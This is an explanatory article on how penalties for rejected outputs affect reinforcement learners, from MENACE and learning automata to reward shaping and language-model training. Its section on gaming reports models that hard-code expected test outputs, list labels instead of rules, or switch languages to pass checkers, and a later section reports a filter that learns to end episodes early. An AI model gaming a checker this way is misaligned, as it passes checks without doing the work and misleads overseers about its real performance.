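# How penalising rejected outputs shapes what learning systems do next

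## What it means to penalise a rejected output

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The reward often depends on a checker, which can be a person, a program or another model that accepts or rejects each output. A negative reward for a rejected output is called a penalty.

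A penalty makes the rejected output less likely next time, but does not by itself determine what replaces it. The system may move to a correct output, another wrong one, no output at all, or one with the same fault in a form that the checker misses. Which of these happens depends on the learning rule, the size of the penalty, the checker's mistakes, and whether the rejected output still takes effect.

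### The loop

In *CodeRL*, for example, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on programming problems stated in English. The model wrote a program, and the training system ran it against the problem's unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the result a correct program should return. The outcome set the program's score: −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1.0 if it passed them all. The training algorithm used that score to adjust the model's parameters slightly, and the adjusted model wrote the next program.

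The model in this loop is the policy, the rule that gives each possible output a probability. Reward is the number given for a single step, and return is the total over a whole attempt, often with later rewards discounted. A program is rewarded only once, when it is complete, so its reward and return are the same, whereas a game player may collect rewards over hundreds of moves. The policy produces an output by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to its current probabilities. An output that the policy never samples never reaches the checker, so it cannot be penalised directly. Because penalties change the policy, they also change which outputs are checked later.

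Most modern policies are neural networks that first compute a score, called a logit, for every option. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions, in which every action has a logit of 1.0 and therefore a probability of 0.25. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, one action's probability can fall only if another's rises. A language model does the same calculation over its whole vocabulary for each token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a complete program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

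The policy gradient is a common way to turn returns into changes of the parameters. For each sampled output, the algorithm finds the small change that would make that output more likely, then multiplies the change by the return. A positive return moves the policy towards the output and a negative return moves it away. With $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the sampled output, $r(y)$ for its return, $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $J$ for the average return that training tries to raise, the formula is

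$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over outputs sampled from the current policy. Le and colleagues approximated it with one sampled program per step. In the four-action example, if the policy samples the first action and the return is +1, the gradient is +0.75 for that action's logit and −0.25 for each of the others. If the return is −1, the gradient is −0.75 for that logit and +0.25 for each of the others.

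Systems rarely use the raw return in this formula. Le and colleagues first subtracted the return of a baseline, a program that the model wrote by taking its most likely token at every step. If the baseline does not compile (−1.0) and the sampled program runs but fails a test (−0.3), the difference is +0.7, and the update makes a rejected program *more* likely. Among the ways of computing the return that they compared, the one without a baseline performed worst. They attributed this to the heavy penalty that every incorrect program then received, even one better than the baseline.

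Subtracting an average can also turn a score of zero into a penalty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes the method used to train most open reasoning models. The policy samples a group of answers to one question, each answer scores 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, and each rejected answer gets −0.25 before a final rescaling. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the rejections produce no update.

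### Four uses of a rejection

Penalising a rejected output is one of several ways a designer can use the rejection, and the choice determines how much the system learns from it.

The simplest penalty is to discard the output. Le and colleagues describe earlier program-writing systems that produced many candidates, ran the example tests that came with the problem, and kept those that passed. The user gets better programs, but the model's parameters don't change, so the next batch will contain the same mistakes at the same rate. In screening, the designer also drops the rejected outputs from the training data and trains the model on the rest, which gives it examples of acceptable work but no information about what failed.

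Masking rules out invalid actions before the policy chooses. In Huang and Ontañón's example, the third of four actions is against the rules, so the program replaces its logit with a very large negative number, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0.00 and 0.33. The gradient for the masked logit is zero, so the policy learns nothing about the forbidden action from this situation, and only the mask records that it is invalid. Masking needs a checker that can reject outputs in advance, such as the rules of a game, so unit tests are unsuitable because they can only run on a finished program.

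With blocking, the policy chooses an action and the checker stops it before it takes effect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learning system play Atari video games for the first four and a half hours of training. Whenever the system chose an action that would lead to what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person sent the game a safe action instead. The system then observed the safe action's consequences as though its own choice had caused them, which on its own would make the blocked action look harmless. The person also replaced the game's reward with a penalty, and only this penalty marked the original choice as bad.

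A designer can also penalise an output without blocking it. The output takes effect, the learner receives a negative reward, and its policy changes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two language models on mathematics problems, penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones, and both models still improved. However, the learner has to make the error first. Saunders and colleagues point out that a system with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. A penalty also alters the reward for the task as a whole, so a badly chosen one can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

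### Why a rejection carries less than a correction

A rejection rules out one wrong output, whereas a correction supplies the right one. If exactly one of 1,000 equally likely outputs is right, a rejection leaves 999 candidates and provides about 0.0014 bits of information, while a correction leaves one candidate and provides about 10 bits. After a rejection, the learner still has to find the right output by further sampling, and which outputs it tries depends on its existing preferences.

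A bare rejection is also vague about the output that it does concern. Le and colleagues note that one stray space can make an entire Python program invalid. If the penalty falls evenly on the whole program, it pushes down the correct lines along with the faulty one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, tried to narrow the target by using the error messages:

- For an error that the message traces to a line, such as an undefined name, the tokens of that line alone receive a penalty of −0.3.
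- For a timeout or runaway recursion, the whole program receives the penalty, since the fault lies in its overall logic.
- For wrong indentation there is no penalty, because the message does not locate the cause reliably.

A second reward grows with the share of tests passed, from −0.3 for none to +1.0 for all, so a program that passes half of them earns 0.35. The learner can now tell a nearly correct program from a hopeless one, and it can often tell which line is at fault, but it still has no information about what that line should have been.

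Correction requires someone to provide a correct program. Le and colleagues first trained the model that writes programs on reference solutions for up to ten passes through the data, then continued this training, at equal weight, alongside training on rewards from the tests. They also trained a separate repair model to produce the correct program from a failed program and its type of error. Many practical systems mix rejection and correction like this, which makes it hard to credit an improvement to the penalties alone.

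### Checkers and their two errors

All of this assumes the verdict is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. A checker can reject a correct output (a false rejection), which penalises good work, or accept an incorrect one (a false acceptance), which rewards bad work. Nearly every kind of checker can make both errors.

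| Checker | What it examines | Example of a false rejection | Example of a false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Whether a move is legal | Only through a programming bug | Only through a programming bug |
| Answer-matching rule | Whether the final answer equals the key | "0.5" where the key has "1/2" | A wrong key, matched by a wrong answer |
| Unit tests | Results on a chosen set of inputs | A correct program that meets a defective test | A program that fails only on untested inputs |
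| Safety filter | Signs of forbidden content or commands | A harmless question with an alarming word in it | A harmful request in unusual wording |
| Person | Whatever the person can judge in the time available | A correct answer in an unfamiliar form | A fluent answer with a hidden mistake |
| Trained classifier | Likeness to earlier accepted and rejected cases | A safe action that resembles a dangerous one | A danger unlike any in its training data |
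| Language-model judge | Agreement with a reference answer or written criteria | A valid variant of the reference | A reply that consists of a single colon |

Checkers' error rates can be high. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Most of the mistaken rejections came from differences of language, formatting or notation. They also cite Cai and colleagues' results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge falsely rejected 16.2% and falsely accepted 33.6%.

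Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects outputs depends on what it tests and who built it. Knowing only that the checker is a rule or a judge is not enough to predict which way it will err. Unit tests, for example, are fixed programs, but they tend to accept wrong code. When a language model wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

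Designers can sometimes trade one error for the other. Saunders and colleagues replaced the human overseer with a classifier that gave each action a danger score and blocked every action above a threshold. A low threshold lets few catastrophes through but also blocks many safe actions, perhaps so many that the player cannot learn the game. Saunders and colleagues call a missed catastrophe a "false negative", while Gupta and Joshi use the same term for a correct answer that the checker rejected.

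### Honest responses and gaming

When a check can falsely accept a faulty output, a learner can avoid the penalty either by fixing the fault or by producing a faulty output that passes. Suppose that tests reject a program because it sorts lists wrongly. The learner's next program might sort correctly, or it might recognise the three lists in the tests and print the expected results, which would pass even though the program still cannot sort. The second program games the rejection signal, meaning that it lowers the chance of rejection without removing the fault that the rejection was meant to remove. This is a form of reward hacking, which is getting a high reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the intended task.

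In 2022, Le and colleagues warned that a model might occasionally hard-code the answers in one of their benchmarks, because the tests formed part of the problem statement. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes the same weakness in the checker, which can reward code that does not implement the function if it runs only the visible tests or takes printed text as evidence of correctness. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the policy gradient raises the probability of whatever earned a high return, regardless of how the output earned it.

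Some cases are harder to classify. Gupta and Joshi mention an experiment in which the checker rejected answers in English and the policy began answering in Chinese. If the English answers were correct, they had no fault to remove, and switching languages only worked around a false rejection.

The rejection rate falls whether a system responds honestly to the penalty or games it, so a falling rate is not evidence of either. Nor does it show that the system is doing the task. Huang and Ontañón trained policies to harvest resources in a small strategy game. On a 10×10 map, with no penalty for invalid commands, the trained policies still picked an empty or otherwise invalid unit about 90 times per game and a unit that was not theirs about 103 times, in games of at most 200 steps. A penalty of 0.01 per invalid command brought both counts to zero, but the average return was only 0.5, against 40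 for policies trained with masking. The penalised policies were not gaming the penalty, since they had stopped making invalid selections, but they harvested very little.

Telling an honest pass from a gamed one requires a second check that looks for the fault in a different way. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to study some examples and write down the logical rule behind them, but the checker tested only whether the output gave the right label to each example. Some trained models stopped looking for rules and listed the labels one by one, which the checker accepted. The researchers then put the same outputs through a stricter check, which required an answer to still hold when the puzzle changed its form but kept its logic, as a real rule would and a list of labels would not.

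## Early learning machines that were punished for errors

The basic effects of a penalty appear in machines simple enough to analyse by hand, several of which researchers built and studied between the early 1960s and the 1980s. In most of these designs, the machine's behaviour depends mainly on how strongly a penalty changes the policy compared with a reward.

### MENACE

In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie had little access to computers, so he built a learning machine from matchboxes. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) calls it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. It played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moved first. Each position it could face had its own box, and rotations and reflections of a position shared one. Michie's paper gives 287 boxes, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Machine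 Learning Explained*, counts 304.

Each box contained coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. To choose a move, the operator shook and tilted the box, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front determined the square. The mixture of colours in the boxes was the machine's policy. After a loss, the operator removed the selected bead from each of the three or four boxes used in the game. After a draw, the operator returned each bead with one extra of the same colour, and after a win, with three extra.

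At the start, the opening box held four beads of each colour, and the boxes for the second, third and fourth moves held three, two and one. Michie wanted late moves to change fastest because more recent choices probably deserved more of the blame for a loss. Brooks counts 12 beads in the opening box, in three colours that stood for a corner, an edge and the centre. One loss lowered the probability of playing the same opening again from 4/12 (33%) to 3/11 (27%). In a fourth-move box with one bead for each of three squares, one loss lowered the probability of repeating the move from 33% to zero. Brooks points out that the machine would then never make that move again. The operator added beads only in the colour just drawn, so a colour that had disappeared from a box could not come back.

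If MENACE lost often enough, a box could run out of beads. The machine then had no move in that position and resigned. This did no harm late in a game if every remaining move lost anyway. But twelve straight losses at the start would have emptied the opening box, and after that the machine could not have played the games it needed to win beads back. This is an early case of penalties leading to abstention, where a system stops acting. Builders of later copies put more beads in the early boxes to prevent it.

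*A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* (Gardner, 1991) describes Michie's first tournament against MENACE, which lasted 220 games over two days. After 17 games the machine had abandoned every opening except the corner, and after 20 it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves to trap it, which worked until the machine learned to counter them, and he gave up after losing eight games out of ten. All three openings lead to a draw if both sides play correctly, so the two that MENACE dropped were sound. Michie had confiscated beads for moves that came before a defeat, including moves that had not caused it.

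The tournament is weak evidence of how well the method works in general. Brooks reports that neither he nor others who simulated MENACE saw it do nearly as well, and he suspects Michie trained it with carefully chosen games and then played rather randomly against it.

Michie's computer version replaced the beads with odds. After a win, the program multiplied the odds of each move it had played, and after a loss it divided them by the same number. The number was larger for moves near the end of the game. If a move had odds of 2 to 3 (a probability of 0.40) and the multiplier was 2, a win raised the odds to 4 to 3 (0.57) and a loss lowered them to 1 to 3 (0.25). Division never reduced the odds to zero, so no move disappeared completely. Even so, when the program learned against a random opponent, neither of two runs reached faultless play. Michie thought this was almost certainly because the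 reinforcements were too strong and had led the program to "premature conclusions" that further play never entirely corrected.

He then changed the program to compare each result with a running average of past results, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A draw now earned a reward if the program usually lost and a penalty if it usually won. Nearly sixty years later, Le and colleagues used the same idea when they subtracted a baseline from their program-writing model's return.

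### Tsetlin's automata

In 1961 the Soviet mathematician Michael Tsetlin studied a simpler problem, in which a machine repeatedly chooses among the same few actions. After each choice, the environment randomly either penalises the machine or does not. Action 1 brings a penalty with probability $c_1$ and action 2 with probability $c_2$, and the machine does not know these probabilities.

Narendra and Thathachar's survey *Learning Automata* (1974) compares this to a student answering a multiple-choice question for a teacher who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. The student can still learn, because the teacher rejects the correct answer least often. If action 1 is correct and action 2 is wrong, the teacher is a checker with a false rejection rate of $c_1$ and a false acceptance rate of $1 - c_2$.

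Suppose that action 1 is penalised with probability $c_1 = 0.2$ and action 2 with probability $c_2 = 0.6$. A machine that chooses at random receives a penalty on 40% of turns, and one that always chooses action 1 receives a penalty on 20%. The simplest learner repeats its action after no penalty and switches after a penalty. It therefore switches after 20% of its turns on action 1 and 60% of its turns on action 2. In the long run, it must switch equally often in each direction, so it spends three quarters of its turns on action 1 and receives a penalty on 30% of all turns.

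Tsetlin's automata improve on this by remembering how well an action has done. Each action has a row of $N$ states. A turn without a penalty moves the machine one state deeper into the row, a penalty moves it one state back, and only a penalty in the first state makes it switch. Balancing the moves between neighbouring states gives these long-run figures for the example:

| States per action | Share of turns on the better action | Average penalty rate |
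|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.968 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.201 |

With more memory, a single undeserved penalty no longer makes the machine abandon a good action. Baba notes in *Learning Behaviors of Stochastic Automata and Some Applications* that Tsetlin's machines approach the best possible behaviour only under some conditions, one of which is that the better action is penalised no more than half the time. If the two actions are penalised with probabilities $c_1 = 0.6$ and $c_2 = 0.8$, the machine drifts back towards the switching point whichever action it is using, and its share of turns on the better action never exceeds 0.75, no matter how many states it has.

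### Reward-penalty and reward-inaction

In 1963 Varshavskii and Vorontsova, also in the Soviet Union, replaced the rows of states with probabilities that change after every response. Narendra and Thathachar gave the name "learning automaton" to machines of this kind. The earliest rule that they describe is the linear reward-penalty scheme. Suppose there are $r$ actions and the automaton chooses action $i$. If there is no penalty, every other action gives up a fraction $a$ of its probability to action $i$:

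$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + a(1-p_i), \qquad p_j \leftarrow (1-a)\,p_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

If there is a penalty, all the probabilities shrink by a fraction $b$, and the other actions share the freed probability equally:

$$p_i \leftarrow (1-b)\,p_i, \qquad p_j \leftarrow (1-b)\,p_j + \frac{b}{r-1} \quad (j \neq i)$$

With two actions there are four possible turns:

| Turn | Probability | Change in $p_1$ |
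|---|---|---|
| Action 1, no penalty | $p_1(1-c_1)$ | $+a\,p_2$ |
| Action 1, penalty | $p_1c_1$ | $-b\,p_1$ |
| Action 2, no penalty | $p_2(1-c_2)$ | $-a\,p_1$ |
| Action 2, penalty | $p_2c_2$ | $+b\,p_2$ |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the results gives the average change in one turn:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p_1] = a\,p_1p_2\,(c_2-c_1) + b\,(c_2p_2^2 - c_1p_1^2)$$

The first term comes from the rewards. It raises $p_1$, the probability of the better action, and shrinks to zero as either action's probability approaches 1. The second term comes from the penalties and does not vanish there. When the automaton chooses action 1 every time, the second term is $-b\,c_1$, so occasional penalties on the better action push the automaton back towards the worse one.

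With equal step sizes, $a = b$, and because $p_1 + p_2 = 1$ the whole expression simplifies to $a(c_2p_2 - c_1p_1)$. The average stops moving when $c_1p_1 = c_2p_2$, which gives

$$p_1 = \frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}$$

In the example, the average probability of choosing the better action, $p_1$, is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. The average penalty rate is $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, against 0.20 for always choosing the better action. The automaton closes only half the gap between random choice and the best choice, and more training does not help. Smaller steps keep $p_1$ closer to 0.75, but neither the step size nor the starting point changes the average. The simple machine that switches after every penalty gets the same result, since it is the reward-penalty scheme with both step sizes set to 1.

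*Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean* (Thathachar and Oommen, 1983) describes the linear reward-penalty scheme as the only algorithm then known whose average probabilities behave like those of such a switching process.

Checker errors therefore limit how accurate this learner can become. At the error rates Cai and colleagues measured on competition mathematics, an automaton choosing between one right and one wrong answer would settle at about 91% correct with the rule-based checker and about 80% with the language-model judge. It could reach 100% only if the checker never rejected the correct answer.

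The linear reward-inaction scheme sets $b = 0$, so a penalty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Tsypkin and Poznyak called the machine a "benevolent automaton" for this reason. The second term in the average change disappears, and the first is positive whenever $p_1$ is between 0 and 1, so on average the automaton always moves towards the better action. Narendra and Thathachar call the scheme ε-optimal, which means that a small enough step size brings the average penalty rate as close as desired to the lowest possible rate.

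The automaton can still converge on the wrong action. Early papers reported that the scheme always found the best action, because the average of $p_1$ keeps rising and cannot exceed 1. Narendra and Thathachar explain that this is a mistake, because an average can keep rising without reaching 1. If nine runs in ten end at 1 and the tenth ends at 0, the average levels off at 0.9. Once an action's probability is close to zero, the automaton hardly ever tries it, so the action has little chance to earn the rewards that would raise its probability again.

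The risk depends heavily on the step size. In the running example, starting from equal probabilities with $a = 0.5$, there is about a 12% chance that the better action never earns a reward and the automaton locks in the worse one. With $a = 0.1$, that chance falls to about 3 in 100,000, though the automaton can also lock in the worse action after the better one has earned a few rewards. Narendra and Thathachar also found that, across the schemes they surveyed, faster learning almost always made convergence on the wrong action more likely.

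Narendra and Thathachar cite a theorem that a scheme can use penalties and still be ε-optimal if each update multiplies the probabilities of all the unchosen actions by the same factor, within certain limits. An action with almost no probability then gains almost nothing when another action is penalised. The linear reward-penalty scheme does not meet this condition because it gives every unchosen action an equal share of the freed probability, including actions with good evidence against them.

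### The associative reward-penalty rule

A learning automaton looks for one action that is best overall. Most tasks require different actions for different inputs, which MENACE could provide only because it had a separate box for each position. In 1985 Andrew Barto and P. Anandan published the associative reward-penalty rule, which lets a single unit with adjustable weights learn which output suits which input.

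The unit multiplies each number in the input $x$ by a weight, adds up the results, and adds random noise. Its output $y$ is +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. Let $m$ be the average output for that input under the current weights $w$, and let $\rho$ be the step size. The update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \rho\,(y - m)\,x \quad \text{after a reward}$$

$$w \leftarrow w + \lambda\rho\,(-y - m)\,x \quad \text{after a penalty}$$

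A reward moves the unit's average output towards the output it produced, and a penalty moves the average towards the opposite output. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes the step after a penalty smaller.

If the unit produces +1 for some input 90% of the time, $m = 0.8$. When it produces +1, a reward causes a change proportional to $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and a penalty causes a change proportional to $-1 - 0.8 = -1.8$, multiplied by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, a penalty for the preferred output therefore has nine times the effect of a reward. If +1 is correct but is penalised 20% of the time, the average change when the unit produces +1 is proportional to $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 1.8 = -0.20$, so the unit becomes less likely to produce the correct output. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the average is +0.142, and the unit can become more likely to produce it.

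If the input never changes, the unit balances at the same point as a two-action automaton with $b/a = \lambda$. For the earlier example, with small steps, setting the average change to zero gives:

| Penalty step relative to reward step | Probability of the better action | Average penalty rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.219 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.202 |

Barto and Anandan proved a similar result for many inputs, provided that no input pattern is a weighted sum of the others and the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the unit learns to produce the better output more than half the time for every input, and that probability approaches 1 as $\lambda$ approaches 0. At exactly zero, the rule learns only from rewards and can lock in a wrong output, as the reward-inaction scheme can, which is why a small penalty step is used instead of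 none.

Penalties are even less informative when a learner produces several outputs at once. *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning*, a 1989 paper by David Ackley and Michael Littman, trained networks that produce a string of zeros and ones and receive one verdict on the whole string. After a success the network moved towards the string it had produced, and after a failure towards the string with every digit reversed. Ackley and Littman found it important to use a smaller learning rate for punishment than for reward. Reversing a wrong one-digit answer always gives the right one, but reversing a rejected eight-digit string gives only one of 255 alternatives, and most of the original digits may have been correct.

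### Rocchio's relevance feedback

Document search led to a similar imbalance by a different route. Joseph Rocchio's relevance feedback, published in 1971, came out of work on SMART, an experimental search system from the 1960s. The system represents the query and every document as a vector, a list of numbers giving the weight of each word, and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query. The user marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the system calculates a new query:

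$$q_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,q_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta}{|D_r|}\sum_{d \in D_r} d \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{|D_n|}\sum_{d \in D_n} d$$

$D_r$ is the set of accepted documents and $D_n$ the set of rejected ones, so the formula adds the average accepted document and subtracts the average rejected one. Common settings are $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.75$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, which give rejected documents a fifth of the weight of accepted ones. Some systems set $\gamma$ to zero and ignore rejections.

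One reason is that accepted documents tend to resemble each other, so their average describes what the user wants. Rejected documents can be irrelevant in many unrelated ways, so moving away from their average does not lead toward any particular kind of document.

Rejected documents also contain many of the user's search terms, since the same query retrieved them. Suppose someone searches for "jaguar speed", meaning the animal, and each word has a weight of 1. In the accepted pages, the average weights are 0.8 for "jaguar", 0.5 for "speed" and 0.6 for "cat". In the rejected pages, they are 0.8 for "jaguar", 0.6 for "speed" and 0.7 for "car". With the common settings, the new query has weights of about 1.48 for "jaguar", 1.29 for "speed" and 0.45 for "cat". The weight for "car" is negative, so systems usually set it to zero. If $\gamma$ were 2, the weights of the user's own words would fall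 to zero for "jaguar" and 0.18 for "speed", leaving "cat" as the main search term.

### Trying alternatives and settling

The automata that learn least from penalties do best in a stable environment but adapt badly to change. Suppose the two actions in the running example exchange their penalty rates after long training. A reward-inaction automaton that has settled on action 1 now receives a penalty on 60% of turns, but these penalties don't change its behaviour. The reward-penalty automaton still tries action 2 on a quarter of its turns. It shifts until it chooses action 2 with probability 0.75, and its penalty rate returns to 0.30.

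Narendra and Thathachar describe this weakness of ε-optimal schemes in slowly changing environments. They report that the linear reward-penalty scheme seems to work well enough if the change is slow enough. They also suggest ways to keep an ε-optimal scheme flexible without penalties, such as regularly resetting all the probabilities to equal values or stopping any of them from reaching 0 or 1.

Penalties keep these learners trying alternatives, so they can recover from an early mistake or adapt to a change. But noisy feedback also penalises good choices, and penalties that are weighted too heavily prevent the learner from settling on the best one. MENACE is a partial exception, because each lost bead pushed it towards other moves only while beads for those moves remained. The other systems' designers mostly dealt with this conflict by giving penalties a small weight. Unequal weighting of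 accepted and rejected samples also appears in the training of language models.

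## When a penalty changes which behaviour is best

For a learning automaton, the best action is the one that brings the fewest penalties. Most later systems also have a task, and their reward combines points for the task with penalties for rejected outputs. The optimal policy is the one with the highest average return, so adding a penalty can make a different policy optimal. If that policy is unwanted, a better learning algorithm does not help, because it finds the policy more reliably.

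### The bicycle that rode in circles

In a well-known example, rewarding progress without penalising retreat led a system to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained the system to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. They used reward shaping, which means adding rewards or penalties to the task's own reward, to give it extra reward for riding towards the goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The system earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it.

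Klassen reduces the problem to four positions on the way to a goal. Each step between positions loses 1 point, and the last step, from the fourth position to the goal, earns 100. The shortest route from the first position therefore earns 97. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward between positions, the shortest route earns 106. But a step forward followed by a step back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the learner can always raise its return by making another such detour before reaching the goal.

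A penalty of 3 points for every step back fixes this. A detour then scores 2 − 4 = −2 points, as it did before the designer added anything, so the shortest route is best again.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives every state $s$ (every situation that the system can be in) a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When action $a$ takes the system from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping reward is

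$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In the bicycle example, $\gamma$ is 1 and the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. The theorem is that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a path. For a path of three steps, the sum is

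$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so after $T$ steps the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the starting state does not depend on the policy, and that the first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Under these conditions, the return of every policy from a given start changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

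Every step around a loop can earn shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point to correct the claim, sometimes used to explain the theorem, that a loop earns none. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and every state has a potential of −10, each step earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point. The discounted total is 10 points whether the system goes round in circles or does anything else.

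Tasks that end need one more condition. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that no further step subtracts the final state's potential, so it stays in the total and can bias the choice between endings. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and a task has a good ending worth 4 points and a poor one worth 1. If their potentials are 0 and 5, the good ending still earns 4 but the poor one now earns 6 (leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both). The usual solution is to set the potential to zero at every ending.

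Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible task. *Robusta* (2021) restates their claim that, for any shaping reward without the potential-based form, there is some task in which no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it. The only other change with this guarantee is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. A different kind of shaping may still do no harm in a particular task.

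If an optimal policy never incurs a penalty, it remains optimal when the penalty is added. Its return is unchanged, and the returns of all other policies stay the same or fall. Huang and Ontañón's harvesting game meets this condition because good play requires no invalid commands. Harvesting still gave the highest return, but their penalised policies harvested little because of the way they learned.

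### Why penalties for rejection are different

Potential-based shaping later offsets any reward it adds, whereas a penalty for a rejected output is normally permanent. Suppose that a checker rejects a proposal and the system stays in the same state to try again. Then $s' = s$, and the shaping reward is $(\gamma - 1)\Phi(s)$. This is the same for every action that leaves the state unchanged, and it is zero if $\gamma$ is 1. Waiting also leaves the state unchanged, so no choice of potentials can subtract 1 point for a rejected proposal and nothing for waiting.

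A designer can't get round this by making the number of rejections so far, $k$, part of the state and setting the potential to $-k$. With $\gamma = 1$, each rejection would subtract 1 point, but the potential has to be zero at the end, so the final step would add back all $k$ points and the total penalty would be zero.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes two attempts to allow arbitrary added rewards without changing the optimal policy. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any such reward into a potential-based one, with potentials that depend on the action and the time as well as the state. In 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. Their own method reduces the added reward to zero during training. This works for a penalty meant only to guide learning, but a penalty that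 represents real harm, such as damage from a dangerous action, has to stay.

A permanent penalty can change which behaviour is best when good work is penalised too. This happens if the checker rejects correct outputs, or if even the best available policy makes mistakes before finishing the task.

### When ending early is best

Suppose that finishing a task earns 5 points and takes 12 proposals, and that a checker rejects half of all proposals and deducts 1 point for each rejection. A system that finishes loses 6 points to penalties on average, so its average return is 5 − 6 = −1. A system that quits immediately gets 0. Quitting is therefore the best policy, even though each penalty is only a fifth of the reward for finishing.

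In general, if the task is worth $V$ and takes $N$ proposals, and the checker rejects a fraction $q$ of them at a penalty of $P$ each, finishing pays only if

$$V > N q P$$

In the example, finishing the task becomes worthwhile if the penalty is below 0.83 or the rejection rate is below about 42%. It also becomes worthwhile after three proposals, because penalties for the remaining nine total 4.5 points on average, less than the reward of 5. The optimal policy therefore never starts the task, but would finish it if someone else had done the first quarter.

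A system without an explicit option to quit may still be able to end an attempt, for example by crashing. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter, a program that checks each command before it reaches a machine and replaces unsafe ones. The filter receives a fixed penalty for every step the machine is outside its safety limits, and a severe enough violation ends the attempt. Under these rules alone, a filter that expected a long run of violations could get a higher return by causing a severe one immediately, which Yin and colleagues call "suicide" behaviour. To prevent this, they added a survival bonus for every time step and a penalty for early termination.

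These additions work only if they are large enough. In the 12-proposal example, finishing beats quitting if the designer gives a bonus of more than 1/12 of a point per proposal, or deducts more than 1 point for quitting. A control task with no natural end needs larger additions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average penalty of 0.5 per step adds up to 50 points, so ending the attempt would still be best if the penalty for ending it were only 40.

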